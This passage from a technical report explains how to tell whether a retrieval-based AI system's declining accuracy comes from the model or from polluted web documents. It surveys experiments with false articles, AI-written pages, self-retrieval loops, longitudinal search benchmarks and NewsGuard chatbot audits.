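Llama, by far the smallest of the five systems, scored 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27.2% with false ones, barely above the 25% it would get by guessing. With clean documents, all five systems scored within 1.4 points of one another, so a test that uses only clean documents can't show which system will answer well with bad ones.

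A test without documents can't show it either. Qwen knew more of the answers than Opus did (83.1% against 78.6%), yet it scored 44.8 points lower than Opus when given false documents. This is a measured interaction between model and web, and it is much larger than the one in the invented table. An operator that replaced Opus with Qwen would gain 0.3 points on clean documents and lose 44.8 on false ones. If the documents also went from clean to false, accuracy would fall from 99.7% to 29.9%. Even the main cause of that fall depends on which change is counted first. Counting the change in documents first assigns 25.0 points to the documents and 44.8 to the model, while counting the change in model first assigns more than the whole fall to the documents.

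The kind of damage mattered more than its severity. Scores with subtle and obvious false answers were within about three points of each other. Moderate contradictions lowered scores more than obvious ones for four of the five systems. Sonnet scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions, 55.7% with subtle ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. But an AI model assigned the severity levels and no human readers checked them, so this pattern may come from how Haiku wrote the articles.

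In the mixed collection, about 79% of the retrieved passages came from damaged articles, yet accuracy stayed between 74.7% and 95.0%. Nine of the twelve damaged versions still contain the right answer, which makes this result less impressive. Even so, Sonnet and Qwen did slightly worse with the mixed collection than with no documents.

These percentages don't predict failure rates on the web. A real page rarely gives the answer to an exam question by its letter, and a multiple-choice question always includes the right answer among its options. The MMLU questions were probably in the models' training data too, so the models could often answer from memory. But the models could not search again or look up who had published a page. One Claude model wrote all the damaged articles, which may have helped or hurt the two Claude systems in a way Yang and colleagues could not measure. The comparison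 between kinds of damage is more likely to apply to the web than the percentages are.

### Accuracy can stay level while AI pages take over

A web full of AI-written text can contain fewer errors than one without it, as it did in a simulation by Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company Naver, described in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then wrote 20 articles per question in the role of an SEO specialist, basing each on a random selection of the ten pages. The researchers added the articles one at a time, raising the AI-written share of the pool from zero to 67%. After each addition, a ranker, either the BM25 formula or GPT-5-nano, picked ten documents. GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them, and a stronger model graded it.

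| Ranker | AI share of the pool (%) | AI share of retrieved documents (%) | AI share of citations (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 |
| BM25 | 33 | 43 | 56 | 69.5 |
| BM25 | 50 | 68 | 77 | 69.1 |
| BM25 | 67 | 81 | 87 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 33 | 45 | 53 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50 | 76 | 79 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67 | 80 | 82 | 70.2 |

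By the end, AI-written articles made up about 80% of what the model read, but its accuracy had changed by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. BM25, which has no learned preference for AI text (source bias), favoured the articles at least partly because GPT-5-nano was prompted to include distinctive keywords from the original pages.

Accuracy held up because the articles were better than the pages they displaced. The grader found the correct answer in 66.8% of the articles and 51.7% of the originals, presumably because each article combined several pages. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" and warn of a collapse in source diversity. They did not measure diversity directly, but the loss follows from the design. All 20 articles come from the same ten pages, so the 30 documents contain little independent evidence beyond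 what was in those ten. If one original has a wrong figure and five articles copy it, a reader who checks several sources will find that they agree on the wrong figure.

The adversarial version of the experiment used deliberately misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote an attractive draft of each without looking at the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. The grader found the correct answer in only 38.4% of these pages. The misleading pages spread much less. When they made up 67% of the pool, they were 19% of the documents BM25 retrieved, down from a peak of 24%, and about 0.1% of those GPT-5-nano picked. At most 0.5% of the answering model's citations went to them. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. If that small fall is real, the misleading pages may have done most of their harm by pushing better ones out of the top ten.

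Steady accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the documents a system reads are still good. Accuracy stayed level while AI text replaced most of the sources, and it hardly moved when nearly a quarter of the retrieved documents were pages written to mislead. In the second case the model was compensating for worse documents, and an operator who watched only the accuracy score would not know how much the score depended on this. If a later model relied more on retrieved documents, accuracy could drop suddenly and the new model could seem to be the cause, even though the bad pages had been there for months.

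### When a model retrieves its own answers

Some of the pages a model reads may come from its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, the academic version of Graphite's work on AI search, simulated this loop:

1. Collect the real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for a question, such as who the best Twitch streamers are.
2. Have a model answer the question ten times from those pages.
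3. Have the same model expand an answer into an online article without changing its substance.
4. Put the article among the model's sources and repeat from step 2, for 10 to 30 rounds.

The experiment had three versions. In "Replace All", new articles replaced every source in each round, and in "Replace One", one article replaced one source. In "Search", the most realistic version, the new articles joined the original pages in a pool, and the model received only what a search of that pool returned.

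For questions that compare named things, such as streamers or restaurants, the researchers counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For general advice, they counted it as collapsed when the two answers in every sampled pair paraphrased each other. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) collapsed. The table shows some of the results for comparison questions.

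| Simulation | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start (%) | Collapsed at end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3.3 | 80.0 |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0 | 73.9 |

The answers also changed as they converged. In one run on the streamer question, xQc went from half the answers to all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had mentioned often at first, disappeared. Across nine runs of the same question, different streamers remained each time. Druck and Smith compare this to rolling a die ten times, getting no twos, and then reweighting the die to match those rolls, so that it can never land on two again.

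After GPT-5.2 Chat received just one of its own articles in the Replace One version, 22.8% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, not far below the 28.7% that collapsed when its own articles replaced everything.

When Druck and Smith added no articles written by the model itself, the answers did not collapse. AI-written text in general doesn't seem to be responsible, because many of the original pages were already AI-written and only 3% of the comparison questions had collapsed at the start. Quality doesn't fully explain why the models preferred to cite their own articles. After allowing for eight ratings of quality, being written by the model itself raised an article's citation rate by 26 percentage points, and AI authorship alone added nothing. The researchers can't tell whether the models were responding to their own style or to content that matched what they would have answered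 anyway.

The simulation differs greatly from live search. It assumes that somebody publishes the model's answer before the next user asks exactly the same question, and that nobody publishes anything else in the meantime. The researchers gave the models no web addresses, so the models could not judge a source by its publisher. The researchers also left out factual questions with one correct answer, where users want the answers to agree. Nobody has shown that live search is collapsing, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out, and OpenAI told Axios that it is constantly refining its search and model behaviour. Druck is Graphite's chief AI officer and Smith is its chief executive, and a finding that a single well-placed page can change AI answers helps the firm sell its advice. The controls are sensible and the raw data are public, so the result is some evidence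 of what can happen, but it does not show how often it happens.

Other research suggests that such a loop can spread errors as well as uniformity. In some set-ups in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents could search for articles that other agents had written. On average, false beliefs reached 84% to 88% of the agents in these set-ups and 7% to 30% in set-ups without search. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a stronger model might accept fewer false beliefs.

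The loop is a problem for any division of blame between model and environment. Suppose an operator runs the same system in spring and autumn, and the answers become narrower because the web has filled with articles based on its spring answers. The two-by-two table attributes the whole change to the web, since the system has not changed. This is correct in that restoring the spring web would restore the spring answers, but the model's own answers helped cause the change in the web.

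The remedy is also less obvious than the table implies. Replacing the model might help even though its weights never changed, because a different model might not favour the old one's articles. Druck and Smith have not yet tested whether models also favour each other's articles. An operator could look for the loop by comparing newly retrieved pages with its own logged answers, but an article that a journalist wrote by hand from a ChatGPT list would be hard to detect.

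### The dispute over fault

Even when the division between model and web is clear, people disagree about what it implies. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews suggested eating rocks, which came from a satirical article, and putting glue on pizza, which came from a joke in a forum. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, called the rocks case a "data void", a subject on which little good material exists. Hardly anyone had seriously discussed eating rocks, and the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that did. On this account, the system had read its sources correctly and the sources were at fault.

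Many researchers reject that defence. Wu and colleagues cite the same incident and argue that a model should weigh a document against its own knowledge instead of repeating it. A company that offers a system for the live web knows that the web contains jokes, spam and lies, so its system should be able to cope with them. By this standard, a system that works only with clean documents is defective even if its weights never change.

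The opposing argument is that no reader can get the right answer from sources that are all false. This applies to the analyst's question about quarterly sales if the company's filing has gone offline and every remaining page copies the same wrong figure. Neither the weights nor the documents then contain the right figure, and even a perfect reasoner could not recover it. Pham Van and Tran found a milder version of this limit. Their system has the model write down what it knows before it answers, then weighs that against the documents. It beat every existing method on their main benchmark, where the model often knew the answer. On questions about housing law, which the Qwen model got wrong 60% of the time without documents, the system scored 2.0 and the ordinary reader scored 11.4.

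Neither argument covers every case. Any modern model has learned enough in training to reject advice to eat rocks, so the data void is a weak excuse for that answer. No model could have known from training that Germain had made up his hot-dog title. But a lone claim on the claimant's own website is poor evidence, and a system that can't find the truth can still avoid asserting a falsehood by declining to answer or saying where the claim came from.

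### The attainable ceiling

One way to make the dispute testable is to ask how well the best available reader does with the same documents. Call that the attainable ceiling. If $A$ is the system's accuracy, $C$ is the ceiling, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new documents, the system's decline splits into two parts:

$$A_0-A_1=\underbrace{(C_0-C_1)}_{\text{fall in the ceiling}}+\underbrace{(C_1-A_1)-(C_0-A_0)}_{\text{growth in the shortfall}}$$

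When polluted documents make a model's answers worse, part of the loss would occur even with the best model, and a better model would have avoided the rest.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how one false article affects the accuracy of models' answers. They had GPT-5 generate four small imitation webs about invented people, companies and laws, so that no model could answer from memory. Models could search and read without limit. In the adversarial condition, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles in place. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Among people who used the same search tool without knowing which condition they were in, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%.

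| | Accurate results (%) | With one false article on top (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the ceiling) | 98 | 93 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 46.9 |
| Shortfall of GPT-5 | 32.9 | 74.8 | −41.9 |

Removing the false article would have prevented the whole fall of 46.9 points, but only about 5 of those points were unavoidable with the article present. The other 42 or so depended on how GPT-5 read the results. In one of the invented worlds, at least four articles gave the maximum fine under a law as $2.5 million, while the false one gave it as $8.7 million. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. It also searched only slightly more when the sources disagreed, making 6.6 tool calls per question instead of 6.5.

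The human figures are rough, because they come from 50 questions in one of the four worlds, and Shah and Ozgur meant them only as a check that the questions were answerable. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may come much closer to the human score. But the drop in the human score would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion that most of the loss was avoidable.

A fair upper limit on a system's score is the best that a reader could do without knowing in advance whether the documents are bad. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Sonnet scored 86.7% without documents and 52.2% with false ones, so ignoring the false documents would have raised its score by 34.5 points. Ignoring clean documents would have lowered its score by 12.7 points. Nobody could meet a standard that required ignoring documents exactly when they are false. The comparison by Shah and Ozgur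 avoids this problem because the people in it weren't told whether the documents were bad.

The result also depends on which models count as available readers. Llama scored 27.2% with false documents. That is at least 59.5 points short when measured against Sonnet's 86.7%, but much of the gap exists because Llama knows less. Llama scored 42.3% without documents, so misplaced trust lowered its score by 15.1 points. The comparison with Sonnet suits an operator that could switch to a better model. Otherwise, Llama's own score without documents is the more suitable baseline.

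A better procedure can raise the ceiling even when the model's weights are fixed. Pham Van and Tran took questions that their Qwen model could answer without documents and gave it a false document for each. The ordinary reader got 8.2% right, although its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the model wrote down what it knew before answering, it got 67.0% right. Before anyone had tried that procedure, most of those errors might have looked like the unavoidable result of bad documents. Any ceiling is therefore provisional, and the share of a past decline that seems unavoidable can shrink as better readers appear.

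## Tests that hold the documents or the model fixed

Filling in the missing cells of the two-by-two table requires an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. Operators can run one with saved documents or saved models, and researchers have published several on systems that search.

### Swapping one component at a time

A simple design asks one set of questions under four conditions:

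- **Closed-book.** The model gets no documents.
- **Known-good documents.** The testers put pages that contain the answer directly into the model's input, so no search takes place.
- **Archived snapshot.** The system searches a saved collection.
- **Live search.** The system works as it does for customers.

If the operator runs all four in spring and again in autumn, the pattern of falling scores narrows down the cause.

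| Scores that fall | Where the cause probably lies |
|---|---|
| Live search only | The live web, or an outside search company's ranking |
| Live search and archived snapshot | The operator's retriever, or the queries the model writes |
| Live search, archived snapshot and known-good documents | How the model or its software handles documents |
| All four | The model, the serving software or the grader |
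| Closed-book only | Facts stored in the weights, or a model that declines more often without documents |

These interpretations are less reliable if the operator has replaced the model. The archived pages date from before the decline and the known-good ones are clean by design, so neither set shows how the new model handles polluted pages. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, such differences between models did not show up on clean documents. If scores fall only on live search, the cause could therefore be that the new model relies too readily on bad pages. Running the old model on the live web as well would show whether this is the cause. To rule out a change in the grader, the operator can save the spring answers and grade them again in autumn.

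In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues ran most of these conditions on research agents, which are models that can search many times before answering. They took 830 questions from BrowseComp, a deliberately hard set from OpenAI, and built a fixed collection of 100,195 pages. Human annotators checked that the collection contained the evidence for every question.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
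|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 3.9 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| Fixed collection, BM25 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 55.9 |
| Fixed collection, neural retriever | 35.4 | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| Known-good documents | 93.5 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 could read the evidence but had great trouble finding it. Replacing BM25 with a neural retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, raised its accuracy by 20.8 points and GPT-5's by 14.2 on the same questions and pages. An operator that switched from the neural retriever to BM25 would see accuracy fall steeply, even though neither the model nor the web had changed.

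A model can also cause a retrieval failure by writing poor queries or giving up early. With the same BM25 retriever, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence pages and GPT-4.1 found 16.4%. GPT-5 searched 23 times per question on average and GPT-4.1 about ten times. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised accuracy by 41.3 points with BM25 and 34.7 with the neural retriever, so in this case the choice of model mattered more than the choice of retriever, whichever was changed first.

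GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, between its two scores on the fixed collection. Google searches different pages and ranks them differently, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

The tools have to stay the same as well. When Chen, Ma and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole pages instead of only the first 512 tokens, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. If an archived test lacks a page reader that the live product has, the resulting difference in scores could look like an effect of the documents. As one precaution, the agents in *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) call a tool named "web_search" even when a closed collection supplies the results, although some of the live reading tools are switched off.

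Fixed collections also tend to leave out the damage that someone studying the web would want to measure. Chen, Ma and colleagues dropped more than a third of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, often because they could not download a page or gather enough evidence. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, restores the missing tasks by having GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro search for pages that still work. Both approaches compare models fairly. But a worsening web would leave some questions without their only good source, and these tests either omit or repair those questions.

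### When documents, queries and labels all change

Search researchers study the opposite case, in which the system stays the same and everything around it changes. In LongEval, a yearly exercise, teams run their search systems on snapshots of one collection taken in different months. LongEval's web data come from the French search engine Qwant and cover June 2022 to August 2023.

*Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) divides the environment of such a test into documents, topics (the queries) and relevance judgments (labels recording which documents suit which query). Items in each can be added, removed or changed. A licensing dispute may remove documents, a news event may bring new queries, and new guidelines may lead assessors to label the same page differently. Changing the labels changes the measurement, but it can lower the score just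 as a decline in the quality of web pages can.

To isolate the effect of the documents, Keller and colleagues ran unchanged systems on newer documents with the old queries and labels. But nobody has judged the new pages, and many measures count an unjudged page as irrelevant, so an excellent new page can lower the score.

The amount of change in a collection is a poor predictor of how much its search results will change. By July 2022, 18,217 of the roughly 1.57 million documents in LongEval's June collection had disappeared, and by September 558,879 had. Yet BM25's top 100 results were about as similar to June's in September (0.603, where 1 means identical) as in July (0.594). Most of the lost pages had evidently not ranked near the top.

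### Measuring against a pivot

LongEval's basic measure of decline is the result delta, the share of its original score that a system has lost:

$$R\Delta=\frac{M_0(S)-M_1(S)}{M_0(S)}$$

$M_0(S)$ and $M_1(S)$ are the scores of system $S$ at the earlier and later dates. The result delta can't distinguish a worse system from a harder environment. Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation*, therefore compare the system with an unchanged pivot system, $P$:

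$$\mathrm{RI}_t=\frac{M_t(S)-M_t(P)}{M_t(P)},\qquad \Delta\mathrm{RI}=\mathrm{RI}_0-\mathrm{RI}_1$$

$\mathrm{RI}_t$ is the system's relative lead over the pivot at date $t$, and a positive $\Delta\mathrm{RI}$ means that the lead has shrunk.

Suppose a system's score falls from 0.40 to 0.34 while the pivot's falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The result delta is 0.06 / 0.40, or 0.15, which means the system has lost 15% of its score. The pivot, which nobody changed, has lost 10%. The system's lead over the pivot has shrunk from 33% to 26%, so $\Delta\mathrm{RI}$ is about 0.07. If the system had also lost 10%, it would have scored 0.36, so about two thirds of its fall seems to be shared with the pivot.

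An unchanged system's score can drop relative to a pivot's because the new documents suit it less well, so the remaining 0.02 may not mean that the system got worse. This happened in the 2025 round of LongEval, as Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) report in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*. The scores below use nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of a system's first ten results.

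| | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (the pivot) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |
| "run1", one team's system | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| Lead of run1 over BM25 | 94% | 54% | 45% |

Between March and May, run1 lost 17% of its score while BM25 improved slightly. Without BM25 for comparison, run1's drop might have been taken as a sign that searching had become harder for every system. Run1's developers had not changed it, but they had built it partly on records of which pages were relevant in earlier months. Other systems that reused such records saw their scores fall sharply too. The most likely explanation is that the records went out of date.

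(Anyone comparing these studies should watch the names. Cancellieri and colleagues use "relative improvement" for the result delta, whereas Keller and colleagues use it for the lead over the pivot.)

A system can also decline relative to others while its own score stays steady. Keller and colleagues tested a system called monoT5, which scored 0.337 on another measure in both June and September 2022, a result delta of zero. BM25's score rose from 0.314 to 0.324 in the same period, so monoT5's lead shrank from 7% to 4%. With only 124 queries, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

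A pivot shows how much of a decline it shares with the system only if both react to the environment in roughly the same way. AI-written text makes this hard to guarantee. Some neural retrievers have learned to favour it. BM25 has not, but it favours pages packed with the right keywords, which an AI model can also write. Suppose such pages push the BM25 pivot from 0.30 down to 0.24 while the system again falls from 0.40 to 0.34. The system's lead grows from 33% to 42%, which could be mistaken for an improvement. If AI-written text hurts the system more than the pivot, the same calculation makes an unchanged system look faulty.

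Keller and colleagues leave the choice of pivot open. For an operator that kept its old system, that system is a better pivot than BM25, because running it on the new web directly fills in one of the missing cells. An operator without its old system could use several pivots of different designs, which would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Whether newer documents still contain the answers

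No retriever can find answers that have disappeared from the documents. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) checked whether this had happened in a collection that had changed a great deal. They took 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, and split the known answers into 640 essential facts. An AI judge then looked for text supporting each fact in the documentation and code of ten online repositories, as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025.

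The 2025 collection supported all but one of the 640 facts, which left 202 of the 203 questions fully answerable, even though LangChain's own repository had shrunk by 67%. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, and other projects made up the difference. For example, one piece of code for loading web pages had moved from LangChain to a competitor, LlamaIndex.

The assistant stopped citing LangChain's official pages mostly because of a reorganisation, and the answers were still available. An analyst who noticed only the missing citations might suspect a broken retriever or a polluted web.

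Supporting text can be present in a collection and still be hard to find. Kuissi and colleagues located it by searching with the known answers as well as the questions, which no user could do. In ordinary searches, the share of essential facts covered by BM25's top 20 documents fell from 57.6% to 48.9%, while the share for the neural retriever Qwen3 (8B) fell only from 87.7% to 86.8%. With BM25 as the pivot, Qwen3's relative lead would have grown from 52% to 78%, although neither retriever had changed and both scores had fallen.

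The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old questions, but technical documentation is a favourable case. Its maintainers have reasons to keep it accurate, and the researchers chose the repositories. The facts also came from the original answers, so the study doesn't test whether those answers are still good advice for the 2025 software. A similar check on the open web would need to look for false pages as well as supporting ones.

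### Subtracting ordinary variation

An AI system can give two different answers to the same question on the same day. If an operator asks each question once before and once after the documents change, some of the answers that differ would have differed without the change. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) describes a method for correcting for this, called the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. The audit runs every question twice with each set of documents, then subtracts the disagreement within each set from the disagreement between the sets.

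For any one question, let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the two answers with the old documents and $B_1$ and $B_2$ the two with the new ones. The function $k$ is 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't. Then

$$w=\frac{k(A_1,A_2)+k(B_1,B_2)}{2}$$

$$c=\frac{k(A_1,B_1)+k(A_1,B_2)+k(A_2,B_1)+k(A_2,B_2)}{4}$$

The excess change is the average of $w-c$ over all questions, where $w$ is the agreement within the sets and $c$ is the agreement between them. Suppose the system answers "Paris" twice with the old documents and "Lyon" twice with the new ones. Then $w$ is 1, $c$ is 0, and the question counts as a full change. If it instead answers "Paris" once and "Lyon" once with the new documents, $w$ and $c$ are both 0.5 and the question adds nothing to the average, because the system may just have become less consistent.

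Ning and Li ran the audit on a DeepSeek model and 400 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The model, instructions and retriever stayed the same while the collection grew from one of the seven parts of FineWeb, a large body of web text, to all seven. Answers from the two collections disagreed 21.125% of the time, but answers from the same collection also disagreed 10.875% of the time. The excess change was 10.25 percentage points, and a tester who asked only once per collection would have reported about twice that. Comparing exact wording would have been much worse, since the wording differed in 74.75% of pairs even with the same documents.

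Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points over the same change, using a strict test that requires an exact match with the answer key. The researchers had 800 before-and-after pairs of answers to compare:

| Change from the small to the large collection | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Matched the key, then didn't | 46 |
| Didn't match, then did | 34 |
| Different answers, neither matching | 155 |

The losses and gains almost cancel out, and accuracy does not reflect the 155 pairs in the last row. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. For instance, it twice named Darth Vader's ship as the Devastator, then twice as the Executor. On 35 of these 40 questions, none of the four answers matched the answer key.

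The experiment tested a larger collection, not a polluted or more recent one. A changed answer can also be an improvement. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty*, the model first said it didn't know, then correctly named Polly Walker. In a separate test on 200 trivia questions, the excess change was 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. With a second DeepSeek model on 100 of the original questions, the excess change was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3.0 points.

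The audit's subtraction is useful for dividing blame between the model and the documents. An operator could freeze the documents and swap the model, then freeze the model and swap the documents, and compare the two excess changes. In a live service where both may have changed, the audit can only show that something did, much like the checks that detect silent changes to an API. Ning and Li suggest using the audit for refreshed indexes and replaced retrievers, but nobody has yet tested it for either purpose.

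### Finding the stage that failed

A tester with complete logs can trace a single wrong answer by checking whether the collection contained the correct answer, whether the search returned it, whether it reached the model's input, and whether the model used it. Muthyam names the failures at the last three steps. In a retrieval failure, no retrieved passage comes from the right source. In a packing failure, the correct answer is missing from the text sent to the model. In a generation failure, the text contains the correct answer but the model still gets it wrong.

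One result from that experiment shows how the label "generation failure" can mislead. When the number of 120-token passages rose from three to five, the share of questions with the answer in the model's input rose from 76.6% to 81.8%, but exact answers fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. By the definitions above, the extra errors are generation failures, which suggests a weak model. However, the question came after the passages, and the software cut off any input beyond 512 tokens, so the model may never have received the whole question on long inputs. Muthyam names truncation as one possible cause, and if that is right, another model with the same limit would have failed too.

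*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors more finely, into 16 types. In one example, splitting a document into passages cut off the sentence that named a company's new online booking platform, and the system replied that the platform was "not specified". In another, the search found a defendant's prison sentence, but a second ranking step placed it too low for the model to receive it.

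Their scheme deliberately excludes faults in the documents. Anyone using it to investigate a polluted collection would have to add that category or would blame the system for every false page. The simpler three-way division has the same weakness. If a spammer's page contradicts a correct page and both reach the model, a wrong answer counts as a generation failure even if the model answered the spring version of the question correctly. Counting failures by stage at both dates is still worthwhile, but the tester also has to check what else was in the input for generation failures.

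### When an early document changes later searches

A bad document can mislead a research agent several steps before anything looks wrong. In an example from Pothuru and colleagues, an agent was asked about the president of a country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. At the second step, they changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in a retrieved document. The agent eventually answered that the documents didn't give the president's name. Of five diagnostic methods, two traced the error to the first step, one to the third, one to the final answer, and only one to the second step, where the document had been changed.

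The successful method repairs one step at a time, keeps the later steps as they were, and tests whether the agent now answers correctly. Another method repairs a step and then has the agent redo everything after it. When the researchers planted false facts at the second step, keeping the later steps located 59% of the faults and redoing them located 14%. Redoing them probably led the second method to identify the wrong step, because both methods try the first step first, and redoing everything after it also removes a fault at the second. An AI judge that read the record located 49%, which could differ from 59% by chance.

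The agents often recovered by themselves, answering correctly in about 70% of cases when the false fact came at the first or second step, but in only 27% when it came at the third. They would probably recover less often on the real web. Pothuru and colleagues changed only the agent's copy of the document, so a later search could still find the true version, whereas a false claim on the web stays there and other sites may copy it.

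The false words themselves entered a later query in only 19 of the 301 cases where the agent searched again. When they do, an investigator can easily blame the wrong component. Under *Doctor-RAG*'s rule, a query that contains a made-up name counts as the model's error. But the query looks the same if the name came from a polluted page two steps earlier, and only a record of every retrieved page would show that the model didn't invent it.

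The four main methods cannot diagnose live traffic as they stand, because each relies on a correct answer supplied by the researchers. An operator could use them on test questions, where it knows the answers and can rerun the agent with a suspect page removed.

### What operators and outsiders can run

Only the operator can rerun an unpublished model after retiring it, replay its own retriever, or read the passages that reached the model on a particular day. So no one else can diagnose a past answer stage by stage, and even the operator can do it only if it kept the logs.

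Outsiders can still hold the documents fixed. Through an API, they can often switch search off, supply their own pages and ask each question twice. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), which Ning and Li used, offers free search over archived crawls and returns each page as it stood when the crawler visited. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), every model searches the same July 2026 copy of the English Wikipedia, with the providers' own web search switched off. If a model scores lower on such a collection next spring, with the same tools, questions and grading, changes to the web can't be the cause.

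An outsider can also hold the model fixed by using published weights, since a downloaded copy doesn't change. They could test that copy with live search every month and compare its scores with a commercial assistant's. If both sets of scores fell, that would point to the web or the search supplier, provided that both systems use the same supplier and react to its results in similar ways.

Results from API tests may not apply to the product that customers use, which may have its own instructions, memory and search supplier. The Claude Code faults, for example, didn't affect the API.

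The pages are the easiest part for an outsider to save and the hardest to recover later. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-searching agents, includes saved excerpts because cited pages can change, redirect, disappear or become blocked. If the analyst with the sales question had saved the pages the assistant cited in spring, the current model could now answer the question once from those pages and once from the autumn pages. If it was right with the spring pages and wrong with the autumn pages each time the test was repeated, over a few runs, that would show that the documents contributed to the error. The analyst would still need access to the old model to find out whether it would have made the same mistake.

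## What audits of chatbots and AI search show about cause

Much of the public evidence that chatbots are getting worse comes from audits, in which outsiders ask live products a set of questions and grade the answers. Auditors can't hold the model or the web constant, so a change in their results usually has several possible causes. The best-known case is from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise to web search, which lets chatbots "pull from a polluted online information ecosystem".

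### More answers, and more false ones among them

For each edition of its audit, NewsGuard picks ten false claims and gives every chatbot three prompts about each. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the prompts as a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by a propagandist. With ten chatbots, that makes 300 responses. NewsGuard classifies each response as repeating the false claim, debunking it, or a non-response, such as a refusal.

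In August 2024, 31% of the responses were non-responses, according to NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). A year later there were none. The rate of false claims, $F$, is the share of prompts that the chatbots answered, $a$, times the share of those answers that were false, $q$:

$$F=a\times q$$

In 2024 $F$ was 0.69 × 26.1%, or 18%, and in 2025 it was 1 × 35%, or 35%. If the chatbots had started to answer everything but their false share had stayed the same, $F$ would have risen by 8.1 points. The higher false share would then have added another 8.9. If the higher false share is counted first, it adds about 6.2 points and the extra answers add 10.9. The Shapley values, which average the two orders, are about 9.5 points for answering more and 7.5 for the higher false share. More than half of the rise came from chatbots answering prompts of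 a kind they used to decline.

The direction of the change also depends on what counts as failure. NewsGuard (2025) reports in the subheading of its press release that the average fail rate had doubled. Later in the release, it gives a broader definition that also counts non-responses as failures. By that measure, the rate fell from 49% to 35%, and the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%. Readers who wanted false claims corrected were better off in 2025, but those who would have taken a refusal as a cue to look elsewhere may have been worse off.

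### Why the web can't be charged with the other 7.5 points

Even the higher share of false answers need not mean that anything had got worse, because the chatbots of 2024 probably declined the prompts they were most likely to get wrong. If they had answered those prompts too, and 55% of the answers had been false, the total for 2024 would have been 18 + 0.31 × 55, or 35%, the same as in 2025. Nobody knows how they would have done, but 55% is not absurd for prompts that the chatbots or their makers had treated as risky.

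The models had changed too. ChatGPT, for instance, had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and several chatbots had gained web search, which changes the system even if every page on the web stays the same. A third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist. Whether a chatbot agrees to write propaganda depends mostly on its training and instructions, not on what it finds online.

NewsGuard also uses new false claims each time, and other editions show how much that can matter. The table combines the editions of NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* from July 2024, the first, to December 2024 with those for March, April, June, July and August 2025. The last column is $q$.

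| Edition | False claims (%) | Non-responses (%) | False share of answered prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 26 |
| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
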